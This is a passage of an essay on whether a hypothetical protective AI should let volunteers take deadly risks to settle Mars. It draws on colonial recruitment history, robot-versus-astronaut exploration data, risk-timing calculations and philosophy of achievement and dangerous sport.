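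Magellan had much more trouble finding a crew. Some of the Crown's pilots tried to get out of the voyage, and in April 1519 the king ordered his officials to make them go and accept no excuse. Sailors complained that the pay was too low for such a long and uncertain trip. According to Fernández Morente, recruiters had the call read out in the squares and markets of Seville, then carried it to Cádiz, Málaga and the ports of Huelva with cash for advance wages. They still couldn't find enough men, so the ships' masters hired foreigners who were waiting in Seville for work. Seven recruits took their first pay and never boarded.

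At least two of the people aboard were slaves, and several were boys who sailed with their fathers. Some men did volunteer, including Antonio Pigafetta, an Italian scholar who wrote the voyage's most famous account. But many experienced sailors refused the terms, and those who accepted often got less than the Crown had promised. Officials calculated the final pay of 187 men, but the accounts record full payment for only 77 of them or their heirs. The widow of one sailor, Francisco Ruiz, took part in a claim for his wages that lasted until 1547.

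Virginia was harder to recruit for because the Virginia Company of London, which ran the colony, needed new people year after year. Some of the first settlers fit the popular image of explorers. Gentlemen were six times as common among the first settlers as in England, many settlers were soldiers, and the company hoped they would find gold. In 1609 the company offered land to skilled workers and shares to volunteers who paid their own way.

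These people chose to go, but the company gave them a poor basis for choosing, because it described the venture in terms that its own records did not support. Captain Christopher Newport sailed home in the first summer with hopeful stories of gold mines. John Smith, who did most of the exploring, reported that riches were unlikely, but Encyclopedia Virginia notes that the investors took years to adjust their thinking. The company admitted to early hardships but played them down, and according to EBSCO it went on advertising Virginia as a Garden of Eden. A clergyman preached that God had called the English there as he had once called Abraham.

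Indentured servants worked for a master for several years in return for their passage. They usually signed a contract, so they consented in a sense. But England had more workers than jobs, and a labourer who could not feed himself at home could not easily refuse. He may have chosen sensibly between two bad options, but that is different from wanting to settle a frontier.

Children had even less say. In 1618 the City of London sent a first hundred "vagrants", mostly poor or abandoned boys. On 28 January 1620 the company's treasurer, Sir Edwin Sandys, wrote that some of the next hundred children had said they were unwilling to go, and that neither the City nor the company had the power to force them (letter in British History Online's *America and West Indies*). He asked for higher authority. Three days later, according to *Placing Out*, the Privy Council, the king's body of advisers, made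 the practice legal.

Courts also supplied convicts. Genealogy Quest's *Transported Convicts, 1617 to 1669* transcribes a warrant of November 1622 for John Carter, whom a court had convicted of stealing a horse. According to the warrant, the evidence left it doubtful whether anyone had stolen the horse. But Carter had "an able body", so the sheriff was to hand him over to be sent to Virginia or Bermuda. Encyclopedia Virginia recounts that an English ship brought some twenty captive Africans to Point Comfort in August 1619, and that its crew sold them there for food.

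Nobody can now tell which of the 7,300 emigrants chose freely, but some clearly had little choice. In a pamphlet from July 1620, the company listed 150 apprentices or servants among 650 people settled on its land, and announced that later voyages would carry orphans, the poor and some criminals. The colony's death rate then peaked between 1621 and 1623, so many of the people with the least choice arrived when the risk of dying was highest.

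Plymouth's settlers came closer to being informed volunteers. Bradford describes how they debated the voyage in the Netherlands, where some argued against going because of the risk of famine, disease and attack. But the adults who decided to go took about thirty children with them.

### The argument from precedent

Recruitment records show that many people on earlier frontier ventures went under orders, under false impressions or in chains. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of settling Mars, that we may accept such risks because our ancestors did. Even where our ancestors did accept the risks, it doesn't automatically follow that we may. Earlier societies also accepted press gangs and child labour, and that isn't considered a reason to bring them back.

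Survivorship bias, the error of judging a practice by the cases that lasted because the failures are forgotten, makes the old ventures look wiser than they were. Jamestown is far better known than Sagadahoc, a colony that another group of English investors founded a few weeks later in what is now Maine. Project Gutenberg's *The Virginia Company Of London, 1606-1624* reports that the colony barely got through one winter before the settlers left, and that its backers then gave up.

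Jamestown nearly ended the same way. In the spring of 1610 Governor Thomas Gates decided the colony was hopeless, put everyone aboard ship and set off down the river. On the way he happened to meet a new governor arriving with supplies and reinforcements, and the colonists went back. If the relief ships had come much later, Jamestown might now be as little remembered as Sagadahoc, so its later success doesn't show that the first settlers made a good bet.

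Death was common in England when the first settlers left for Jamestown, but that explains almost none of the danger they faced. Historians working from parish registers put life expectancy at birth in England around 1600 at about 40 years or less, in large part because many people died in childhood. A young adult had something like a 1 per cent chance of dying in a given year, while 63 per cent of the first Jamestown settlers died in eight months.

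It matters more for the years of life lost with each death. A man of 30 in 1607 could expect perhaps thirty more years, while the 35-year-old Mars volunteer in the earlier example would lose fifty. The 2 per cent yearly risk of death in that example is about double the ordinary risk for a young adult in 1607, but around ten times the ordinary risk or more for a 35-year-old in a rich country today. The hundred would be leaving much safer lives than Magellan's sailors did.

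Magellan's backers also had to send people to learn whether ships could reach the Spice Islands by sailing west. Robots could do most of the hundred's work on Mars, and appeals to Magellan leave out this main difference. The air mail is a more useful precedent. Trains could already carry letters across the United States, but the Post Office accepted the deaths of more than thirty pilots to make the mail faster. There is hardly any work to do at the top of Everest, yet thousands of people have risked their lives to stand there. So people did sometimes accept deadly risks without any practical need to send a person. Whether they were right depends on what going in person is worth, which precedent alone can't settle.

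The colonial precedents are also weaker because colonists imposed much of the danger on other people. The historian Edmund Morgan, quoted in Encyclopedia Virginia, observed that most of the Jamestown settlers who risked their lives lost them, and "so did most of the Indians who came near them". In August 1610 an English force attacked the Paspahegh, killed fifteen or sixteen people and burned their town. The soldiers then threw the chief's captured children into the river and shot them. The colonists' courage and consent could not have justified these killings. Mars has no known inhabitants, so in this respect the hundred have a stronger case than the colonists they might cite as examples.

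### What the old ventures still support

Part of the argument from precedent still holds despite these objections. Thousands of people who had a fair idea of the danger and could have stayed home competed for places on Antarctic expeditions. According to FreightWaves, flying the mail was a coveted job even though pilots regularly saw their colleagues die. A protective AI that treated every such volunteer as confused or desperate would be wrong about most of them.

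But the clearest volunteers died at lower rates than the colonists did. The death rates for air mail pilots, Antarctic explorers, astronauts and Everest climbers were roughly 1 to 17 per cent. The rates above 50 per cent come mostly from ventures that people entered without knowing the odds, or without a choice. Franklin's men were naval volunteers, but they had no reason to expect that everyone would die. The Plymouth settlers knew the voyage might kill them, but they had no forecast that half of them would die. So there is good evidence that informed people will accept a risk of death of about one in six, but very little that many will knowingly accept one in two. If the AI told the hundred to expect 63 deaths and they still wanted to go, their choice would have no clear precedent in the table.

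Death rates also often fell as people learned. Johnston's 1850s paper *The Geographical Distribution of Health and Disease* reports that one in 8 men in the British navy died in 1779, one in 32 in 1811 and one in 72 in 1836. Peace accounts for part of the last drop, but disease had always killed far more sailors than battle, and Johnston describes a striking improvement after the navy began supplying wholesome food and good water in 1797. Later reassessments of the risk of a Shuttle flight show that it fell about tenfold over thirty years.

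The evidence from Everest is weaker. Huey and colleagues tested men and women separately and found that neither group's fall in deaths was statistically significant. Combining the two groups makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. If the fall is real, it didn't happen because climbers had become more experienced. Fewer of the later climbers had attempted another peak in or near Nepal, and such experience had made no difference to the earlier climbers' chances of dying. Huey and colleagues suggest that better weather forecasts, fixed ropes and the accumulated knowledge of expedition companies may have helped. This is encouraging because a protective AI could also pass on what it learned from one crew to the next, even if no settler made the trip twice.

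Virginia is the exception. Its deadliest years came about fifteen years after the first landing, when the colonists should have known the place well. The company had kept sending people without making sure their supplies would arrive when they did, and the settlers had planted tobacco to sell instead of growing food. A Powhatan attack in March 1622 killed 347 of them. That December the ship *Abigail* brought an epidemic that killed about twice as many, and the population fell to around five hundred. By then the company had plenty of evidence that the settlers it sent were dying, but it kept sending more until it was bankrupt, and it lost its charter in May 1624.

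## Checking whether machines could go instead, or first

The Virginia Company could find out whether a place was deadly only by landing people there, but a protective AI could land robots first or never send people. The machine alternative means doing all or part of the venture's work with robots and AI, without people present. It could prevent every death in the forecast, but it might not give the hundred what they want from going. Supporters of settling Mars usually have four aims, and machines can achieve some of them much better than others.

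| Aim | Can machines achieve it alone? | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Partly now, perhaps almost fully later | Learning how human bodies and groups cope there |
| Building a base | Partly now, perhaps fully later | Repairs that robots can't yet make |
| A refuge for humanity | Only the preparation | Survivors to carry on after a disaster on Earth |
| People living there | By definition, not at all | All of it |

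Better machines can take over more of the science and the construction, but not the last two aims. So the AI has to ask each volunteer which aim makes the danger worth it. Someone who mainly wants to study the rocks might agree to let robots study them instead.

### The case for sending only robots

The science writer Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, argued in *The End of Astronauts* (2022) that robots should do almost all exploration of the Moon, Mars and beyond. As *More machine than human?* (Beichman, 2023) summarises their argument, sending people costs about 50 times as much as sending robots, exposes the crew to radiation and other dangers, and might contaminate the places where scientists hope to find traces of life.

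In an essay, Rees and Goldsmith admit that robots were once far worse explorers than astronauts. In 1972 the first geologist on the Moon noticed some strange orange soil, and nobody claimed that a machine could have done the same. Rees and Goldsmith think robots have since overtaken astronauts and will keep improving, while human bodies will not.

Rees would still let people go, but in *The Future of Spaceflight*, a text based on a 2024 speech, he objects to spending taxpayers' money on it. He estimates that a Mars mission could cost NASA a trillion dollars because the agency has become so cautious since losing two Shuttles. Billionaires and private sponsors could send volunteers more cheaply and at higher risk, and some might accept one-way tickets. He would cheer them on. But he wants everyone to stop saying "space tourism", because the public will take the deaths much harder if it believes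 such trips are routine.

Public funding gives taxpayers a good reason to object, but it doesn't settle how much danger a volunteer may accept. Rees also assumes that safety accounts for much of the trip's cost. If a protective AI could design a safer ship cheaply, it would have no reason to offer the hundred a riskier one to save money.

### Human field work, and what AI has changed

Crawford (2012), in *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, argued by contrast that people work so fast in the field that crewed missions can repay their extra cost. The Apollo 17 astronauts covered 35.7 km of the Moon in three days, while the Mars rover Opportunity took eight years to cover 34.4 km. Apollo crews brought home 382 kg of samples from over 2,000 spots, compared with 0.32 kg from three spots for three Soviet robots.

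Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Opportunity, estimated that a person could do most of what a rover does on a perfect day in under a minute, which would make people about 1,500 times as fast. A field test at a crater in the Canadian Arctic found a smaller advantage. Researchers compared a person in a spacesuit with a rover steered from California and concluded that people could be 10 to 100 times as productive. Crawford also counted scientific papers and found that Apollo had produced over a thousand times as many per day on the surface as Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

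Much of that difference comes from the rocks, which laboratories on Earth studied for decades. A robot with a return rocket can also send rocks home, but the hundred settlers would stay on Mars and bring none back. So one of Crawford's best arguments for sending astronauts gives little support for sending one-way settlers, unless they build a very good laboratory on Mars.

A protective AI also has less reason to hurry than a scientist who wants results within a career. By Crawford's figures, Apollo cost 12 times as much per landing site as the Curiosity rover, so the AI could send rovers to twelve places for the price of one crewed site. Crawford would reply that we would still learn less from twelve rovers than from one crew. He may be right, but sending rovers would avoid risking the crew's lives.

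Since 2012, AI has weakened the rest of his case, some parts more than others. In October 2023 NASA's Perseverance rover began using an onboard planner that rearranges its activities as conditions change, instead of following times fixed in advance on Earth. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover now spends much less time idle. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 per cent.

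In December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first two AI-planned drives on another world. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude models studied images from orbit and chose the route, a job that people had done for 28 years. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers had given Claude data and experience from their years of driving.

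The second drive covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. A person on Earth can walk that far in three minutes, and better route planning doesn't raise the rover's top speed. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 45.22 km by October 2026, a record for another world. That is about 8 km a year, nearly twice Opportunity's pace in Crawford's comparison, but the Apollo 17 crew averaged almost 12 km a day.

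Rovers can also make some scientific choices. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes PIXL, an instrument on Perseverance that measures what a rock is made of. It normally spends 10 seconds on each spot, but its software can extend that to 40 seconds if the first reading looks interesting. The longer readings have corrected some measurements and removed false signs of zinc and yttrium. But scientists on Earth wrote the rules the software follows, and many of its copper alerts were caused by the way crystals scatter X-rays.

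In a field test on Earth, described in *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025) programmed a rover named Zoë with several hypotheses about how a site had formed and let it choose where to look next. Zoë collected more data per round of commands than it did when people directed it. But in the first season it kept finding a clay called kaolinite and wrongly concluded that hot water had formed it, because the researchers had left formation in soil out of the table of possibilities it used. Wang and colleagues caution that the same scientists worked on every version of the test, and that some readings came from handheld instruments. The mistake shows the danger of giving a machine a short list of explanations, but not that people must be on the spot, since the researchers thought one more exchange with the science team would have caught it.

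Crawford cites a NASA survey of 18 exploration skills in which people did better than machines in 13. *The End of Astronauts*, a critical review in The Space Review of Goldsmith and Rees's book, quotes their prediction that by about 2032 to 2042 people would lead in only a couple of these skills, cognition and decision-making. The reviewer objected that the book gave no evidence for this and that AI had disappointed its supporters for decades. AI has since improved much faster than the reviewer expected, but it has improved most at thinking, where Goldsmith and Rees expected people to stay ahead, and more slowly at physical work.

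Crawford's remaining arguments are mostly about moving, drilling and carrying. He pointed out that a highly intelligent rover the size of a matchbox would get stuck at every rock the size of an orange. This is a better argument for larger machines than for people, because a ship that can land a hundred settlers can land large vehicles and drills for robots to use.

The journalist Clarence Oxford reports in *Search for life should be top science priority for first human landing* (2025) that the US National Academies concluded that human explorers can do science that robots alone cannot, particularly in complex terrain that calls for quick decisions. Radio signals take about twelve and a half minutes to reach Mars at its average distance, so nobody on Earth can steer a robot there in real time.

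People could avoid that delay without landing by directing robots from orbit. ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025) describes an experiment in which the astronaut Jonny Kim, on the International Space Station, directed a four-legged robot and a humanoid on the ground. The robots collected scattered sample containers and took them to a lander. A crew orbiting Mars could work the same way, although it would have no soil to shelter under from radiation. This might suit a scientist, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to live on the surface.

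### Building a base before anyone arrives

*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues that construction in space would go far faster with people present, and that robots could take over later. SpaceX's 2025 plan reversed the order, with humanoid robots preparing the site for a crew.

Repairs are likely to be the hard part for robots. When part of Curiosity's drill failed, engineers on Earth worked out another way to drill and sent the rover new instructions. A robot on the International Space Station inspected a mock blocked vent but did not clear the blockage. The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) identifies training as a notable limit for humanoid robots, and some jobs on Mars have no equivalent on Earth to practise on. The report suggests that astronauts could teach robots those jobs on Mars, and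 that the robots could carry on after the astronauts left.

A protective AI could find out how much of this teaching is necessary. It could have robots build the base, run the air plant and make repairs for several years before anyone boarded a ship. If the robots succeeded, nobody would have to risk death to build the base, and the hundred would move into one that already worked. If they failed, the AI would know which jobs needed people, and it might have to send only a few to do them.

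Robots are easier to use in the deep sea than on Mars. Operators on a ship can steer them through a cable with no noticeable delay, and can haul up a broken machine. The case for risking lives to build a habitat is therefore weaker in the deep sea, even if people still want to live in it afterwards.

### A refuge has to survive without supplies

Many supporters of settlement want a second home where humanity could outlast a disaster on Earth. In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) points out that people already have weapons that could destroy their planetary habitat, and argues that this threat will remain as long as humanity has only one. Robots can't replace people here, because the purpose is to keep the human species going.

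But a disaster that ruined Earth would also stop the supply ships, so a refuge has to manage without them. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, says it would take at least a hundred years to build a Martian colony that could feed a million people. The colonists would also have to make their own medicines, pumps and computer chips. The hundred settlers could make almost none of these. If the disaster came in their third year, they would use up their spares and die soon after the people on Earth.

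They could answer that every refuge has to start with somebody, and that an early start might matter a lot because, as Gottlieb explains, humanity could last so long that nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that only a Martian refuge would survive. Finishing the refuge 26 months late would then add about 1 in 4,600 to the chance of extinction. Someone who cares about future lives as much as present ones could think that far worse than the deaths of a few volunteers.

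This argument assumes that holding people back for one launch window also delays the finished refuge by one window. But on a century-long project, having robots dig, mine and build for the first few years might finish the refuge sooner. A disaster that killed the first hundred settlers might set the project back by decades. Gottlieb also leaves open whether settling space would be good overall, because it might create a great deal of suffering.

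Rees, who expects only a small base of adventurers by 2100, calls it "a dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems. He notes that Antarctica and the ocean bed are less hostile than anywhere in the solar system beyond Earth. A refuge in either would be much easier to build, though more of Earth's disasters could reach it. So the refuge argument may justify a long programme of settlement, but it gives the hundred little reason to leave on the next ship.

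### Waiting for the next launch window

Sending robots first delays the people, and that delay has drawbacks. Suppose ten volunteers can leave now with a 20 per cent risk of dying on the way or soon after arrival. If they wait 26 months for the next launch window, they face half that risk, because robots will have tested the landers and the base. The AI should expect two deaths if they leave now and one if they wait. Waiting saves one life on average, but each volunteer loses about two years on Mars.

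The volunteers would spend those two years alive but not where they want to be, so a protective AI that counts only deaths will tell them to wait. If the risk is still falling when the next launch window opens, it will tell them to wait again. A series of delays, each sensible on its own, could keep them on Earth for good.

People who want to live on Mars might care more about how many years they can expect to spend there. For a volunteer with T years left to live, who waits d years and then faces a risk p, that number is

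(1 − p) × (T − d)

The table assumes that everyone would otherwise live to 85 and that the risk halves at each window. It ignores travel time and the yearly danger of living in the settlement, to keep the sums simple.

| Windows waited | Risk | Expected deaths among ten | Expected years on Mars, aged 35 now | Aged 60 now | Aged 70 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
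| 1 | 10% | 1 | 43.1 | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5 | 43.4 | 19.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 42.4 | 18.0 | 8.3 |

By this measure, the 35-year-old should wait for two windows, the 60-year-old should wait for one, and the 70-year-old should leave now. Waiting for even one window loses more than it gains for anyone with less than 19.5 years left, which here means anyone over about 65.

Some volunteers might also lose their chance by waiting. Suppose two of the ten will be too old to pass the medical at the next window. If everyone waits, eight people leave and on average 7.2 survive the journey, compared with 8 if all ten leave now. The AI could do better by letting the two oldest go now and asking the other eight to wait. It should then expect 1.2 deaths, compared with 2 if all ten leave now, and nobody would miss out. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a crew of two would be as safe as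 a crew of ten.

The risk might not halve, either, since the Shuttle and other vehicles got safer only slowly. Waiting reduces the risk only if people use the time to find and fix the remaining dangers. Robots can find a weak landing leg or a leaking air plant, but not the long-term effects of low gravity or isolation on people. If the whole 20 per cent came from dangers that robots can't find, it would still be 20 per cent at the next window.

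In that case someone has to go first, but not all ten do. The AI could send two people and hold back eight until it has seen how they fare. If what it learns halves the risk for the others, it should again expect 1.2 deaths. The first two would have been on Mars for about 20 months when the next ship left Earth, which is long enough to reveal a danger that acts quickly, but not one that takes ten years to appear.

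Asimov wrote a story about sending a person to find a fault that a robot could not. "Risk", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in May 1955, returns to Hyper Base, where engineers have built a ship to travel through hyperspace. Animals come back from such trips physically unharmed but mindless, so the engineers put a robot at the controls. The ship doesn't leave when it should, but it could still leave at any moment. Susan Calvin sends Gerald Black, who told the robot to get lost in the earlier story, to board it and find out why.

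TV Tropes' *Risk* quotes the exchange in which Black asks Calvin whether she is sending him instead of a robot because he is "more expendable", and she tells him that it comes to that. At the end, Calvin reveals that she also chose him because she thought he could analyse the problem better than a robot, and that his hatred of robots and of her would overcome his fear. Taken alone, her first answer makes the story look like a satire about people who value machines above human life. Black discovers that the robot, ordered to pull the control lever "firmly", had used its full strength and bent it.

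In 1955 it was reasonable to assume that only a person could deal with an unforeseen fault. Today a second robot with a camera could probably find a bent lever, so a protective AI would need a better reason to send a person. The unknown effects of low gravity might be one. Even then, the AI could not copy Calvin's method, since she got Black aboard by lying to him and making him angry.

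## Weighing the value of going in person

If robots can build the base on Mars, keep it running and study the planet, nobody needs the hundred there, at least until someone wants to turn the base into a refuge. The hundred would still lose something by staying home, and the AI has to work out what kind of loss that is before it can weigh it against 18 expected deaths.

### Doing something and having it done for you

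In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You could think you were writing a great novel, unaware of the tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do, and that they want contact with a world nobody made up.

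The AI could offer the hundred volunteers a simulated Mars on the same terms, with the dust, the low gravity and the hard work, and no memory of having entered a simulation. Nobody would die. A volunteer who cares only about the experience ought to accept at once, so one who turns it down must want to be on Mars itself. Making the simulation more realistic would not satisfy that wish.

Nozick also described a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever you would have produced yourself. Robots that build the base the hundred would have built are very much like that machine. Nozick found such devices disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

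His examples rest on an intuition that is less reliable than he supposed. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, then asked whether they would leave it for their real lives. In some versions, about half chose to stay. So people may resist plugging in partly because they are attached to the life they already have. That bias can't explain the hundred's request, though, since they are asking to give up everything familiar.

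If Nozick is right, people have a reason to settle Mars in person rather than in a simulation. His argument doesn't give them a reason to want danger, because a settler on a perfectly safe Mars would still actually be settling it.

### Achievement, games and dangerous sport

Most people would admire someone who climbed Everest but not someone who took a helicopter to the top. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, explains the difference by defining an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. The product may be worthless in itself, as standing on a summit is. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement rules out pure luck. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) gives the example of winning a lottery, which is very hard to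 do but takes no skill. Bradford thinks achievements are good because they exercise the will and the power to reason, two capacities central to being human.

On this theory, if the AI designs, flies and lands the ship, the passengers' arrival would be the AI's achievement, even if it was dangerous for them. The passengers could still achieve things afterwards, such as keeping an air plant running, growing food, and staying on decent terms with ninety-nine other people in sealed rooms. This is a problem for the plan to send robots first, because the more the robots finish, the less they leave for the settlers to achieve.

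Difficulty and danger are different, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The AI could leave the hard work to the settlers while storing enough oxygen for them to survive their mistakes. Bradford also doesn't claim that difficulty outweighs everything else. For example, washing clothes by hand is difficult, but most people have better things to do. Her theory gives a reason to value the settlers' work, but no way to weigh achievement against the risk of dying.

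*The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value* measures difficulty in another way, by how hard others would have to work to compete. If robots count as competitors, building a base by hand loses its value once robots can do it easily. It seems more natural to compare people only with people, since people still admire chess grandmasters even though computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s. On that comparison, better robots don't reduce the value of what the settlers achieve.

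Bernard Suits, a philosopher of games, defined playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but accepts a rule against it because there would be no golf without the rule. Settlers who insist on laying their own pipes while robots stand idle are playing a game in this sense. Suits would not have meant that as an insult, since he thought games would be the main thing left worth doing if nobody needed anything. Near the end of the book, though, he imagines people in such a world deciding that a life of mere games is hardly worth living.

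Settling Mars differs from a game like golf because a settler on a one-way mission can't stop playing, and one bad player might kill everybody else. Some of the hundred settlers may not want obstacles at all. The AI could find out by asking whether they would still go if it could put them in a comfortable, finished Martian town immediately and safely. Those who say yes want to live on Mars, while the struggle is at least part of the point for those who say no.

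J. S. Russell has made the best-known case for valuing the danger itself. Howe (2008), in *Remote Sport*, quotes his definition of a dangerous sport as one that itself creates a significant risk of losing or seriously damaging a basic human capacity, well beyond the risks of the player's daily life. Russell argues that such sports offer self-affirmation, because people discover who they are by meeting danger with body, will and judgement together. In a passage from his 2005 paper in Big Think, he describes this as "challenging one's whole self at the limits of one's being". He classes bungee jumping and similar thrills separately, as dangerous amusements.

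Much of the danger on the way to Mars is closer to that of the bungee jump. In the invented forecast, about nine of the 18 deaths happen during launch, transit and landing, when the hundred travellers are mostly strapped in or waiting. They affirm nothing by being exposed to a faulty valve or cosmic rays, because neither tests their judgement. Russell's argument fits work outside the base much better, such as a repair in a dust storm or a long drive over unmapped ground.

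Howe doubts that danger deserves even that much credit. Someone who only wanted risk could drive blindfolded. Climbers want to get up the mountain and come home, and they spend considerable effort and money avoiding harm. Risk helps by making people concentrate and showing them what they can do, and Howe thinks the benefit is self-knowledge, which remote places can provide with less danger. Howe grants that overcoming fear has some value, which is lost if the fear disappears completely.

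An argument about sport also may not apply to a settlement. Russell would say it can, because he holds that the values in sport grow out of ordinary morality. *On the Connection Between Sport and Morality* challenges that view, partly on the basis of Russell's own writing about dangerous sport.

### Why people say they would go

In *Because It Is There* (1999), the economist George Loewenstein treated mountaineering as a puzzle for the economic theory that people choose what gives them the most pleasure or benefit. According to a summary in Greenbook, serious climbers endure extreme cold, frostbite, hunger, exhaustion, altitude sickness and a very high death rate. They tend to say little when asked directly why they climb, so Loewenstein looked for their motives in the literature of mountaineering. He found motives that have little to do with comfort, such as the desire to impress others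 and themselves, to finish what they have started, to master their surroundings, and to find meaning.

Climbing books are a biased sample, since their authors mostly survived and had reason to make the misery sound worthwhile. But the motives they describe are plausible, and each has different implications for a protective AI. People can still find mastery and meaning in a venture that has been made much safer, though it is harder to impress others with one. The urge to finish can itself be dangerous, because it keeps climbers going up after they should have turned back.

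More recent research finds that climbers love danger less than outsiders expect. University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) reports that climbers got their deepest fulfilment from preparation, teamwork and managing risk well, and that awareness of death made the experience more meaningful. Walton College's *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains* adds that climbers came to see survival as part of success. If so, they want a dangerous place where they can keep themselves safe, which is a coherent wish but an awkward one for a protective AI to grant.

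Polls show how many people say they would leave Earth for good. Life.ru's *Билет в один конец* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults in which 16 per cent said they would move to Mars with no way back and 73 per cent said they would not. YouGov's *Sick of Earth?* (2013) found that 9 per cent of Britons would take a one-way trip with Mars One, a Dutch venture that planned to film its settlers for television and later went bankrupt. YouGov (2021) found that 62 per cent of Americans didn't want to spend the rest of their lives on Mars even if promised a safe journey, although those under 35 were slightly in favour. In April 2026 YouGov found that 19 per cent of Americans would definitely or probably live in a colony on the Moon. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but in all four polls men were keener than women.

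Saying yes to a pollster commits no one to anything, and few of these people have imagined an 18 per cent chance of dying before their second year. Even if only one in a thousand meant it, volunteers would far outnumber seats.

People rarely mention danger among their reasons for going to space or staying home. YouGov's *Even if their safe return could be guaranteed* asked Britons in 2026 about a risk-free trip to the Moon, and 49 per cent said no. The most common reason, given by 23 per cent of them, was lack of interest. Another 8 per cent didn't believe the guarantee, and 7 per cent said they would be frightened. So danger isn't the main reason people would stay home, and enthusiasts don't seem to seek it. In *The Mars Delusion*, a sceptical feature, Wismayer (2026) talks to Jerry Stone of the British Interplanetary Society. Stone is excited by the distance, the discoveries and the thought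 of landing on another world. In November 2026 Live Science's *'Life is too brief to leave this planet'* reported that 65 per cent of some 240 readers thought the health risks of a trip to Mars weren't worth it. One reader replied that such risks had never stopped explorers, which is a reason to accept danger rather than to seek it.

### Which dangers a protector should remove

Ebert and Robertson (2013), in *A Plea for Risk*, distinguish two ways to defend a dangerous climb. It might be worth doing despite the risk, because of the views, the company and the challenge. The danger is then incidental, and the climber would lose nothing without it. Or the climb might be worth doing partly because of the risk, which makes the danger essential, since removing it would spoil part of what the climber came for.

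Ebert and Robertson defend the second view, but only for danger that people take on and overcome competently. The climber needs the skill to deal with the risk and good grounds for thinking it acceptable. Someone who survives a reckless climb by luck does not gain this value.

Climbing Everest without bottled oxygen is a good test case. Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler first did it in 1978. Each breath at the summit contains about a third as much oxygen as at sea level, so climbing without bottled oxygen is harder and deadlier. Raymond Huey and Xavier Eguskitza reported in 2000 that about 8 per cent of people who reached the top without it died on the way down, compared with 3 per cent of those who used it. Relatively few people had climbed without it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

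A protective AI that made every climber carry oxygen would probably save lives, but it would also prevent the climb Messner wanted to do, which was one without oxygen. The Himalayan Club's *The Unaccommodated* describes a willingness, even a desire, to be unprotected at high altitude, which other people see as close to madness. For a climber like that, bottled oxygen defeats the purpose of the climb, though less completely than a helicopter ride to the summit would.

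Suppose the protector allows the climb but sends a drone to follow out of sight with oxygen and a stretcher, and to step in only if the climber collapses. The climb is just as hard as before, so on Bradford's theory it is just as great an achievement. Ebert and Robertson would probably say that something is missing, because the climber no longer has to overcome a deadly danger. Rock climbers already disagree about a similar case. Howe cites the writer Dougherty, who considers climbing on bolts fixed in the rock less authentic than placing your own protection as you go, because the bolts remove most of the doubt about a safe outcome.

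The drone therefore separates people who want a hard climb from people who want a deadly one, which banning thin air can't do. Other dangers on Everest are much easier to classify. Falling ice kills climbers regardless of skill, and a forecast that helps everyone avoid it doesn't make the climb less worthwhile, just as Messner's admirers don't think less of him for picking a day with good weather.

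Even an activity that needs danger may not need much of it. Ebert and Robertson argue that an activity with no risk would no longer be mountaineering. That is a reason not to cut the risk to zero, but it doesn't justify leaving it at 8 per cent if 1 per cent is possible, and they praise climbers for reducing risk. It may matter who reduces it, however. A settler who learns to hear a pump failing has overcome a danger, while one whose AI quietly replaces the pump has not. Where it can, a protective AI should teach people to deal with the essential dangers, and should deal with the incidental ones itself.

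| Danger on Mars | Can settlers meet it with their own skill? | What the protector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lander | No, they are passengers | Fix it before anyone boards |
| Cosmic rays | Hardly at all | Shield the base |
| Failing air plant | Yes, if they run it themselves | Train them and keep a reserve of air |
| Long journeys on the surface | Yes | Train them and let them choose |

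Climbers also take on danger only for short periods. Ebert and Robertson cite a rate of about 6.3 deaths per million hours on Denali, the highest mountain in North America. A three-week climb at that rate carries a risk of about 0.3 per cent. The invented Mars settlement has a rate of about 12 deaths per million hours in its first year and 2.3 afterwards. After the first year, an hour in the settlement is safer than an hour on Denali, but the settler is exposed for almost 9,000 hours every year and never returns to safety. Nobody needs thirty years of continuous danger to test their character, so the argument for essential danger covers a few chosen journeys and repairs, and very little of the 2 per cent yearly hazard.

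### Whether going still matters if AI can do everything better

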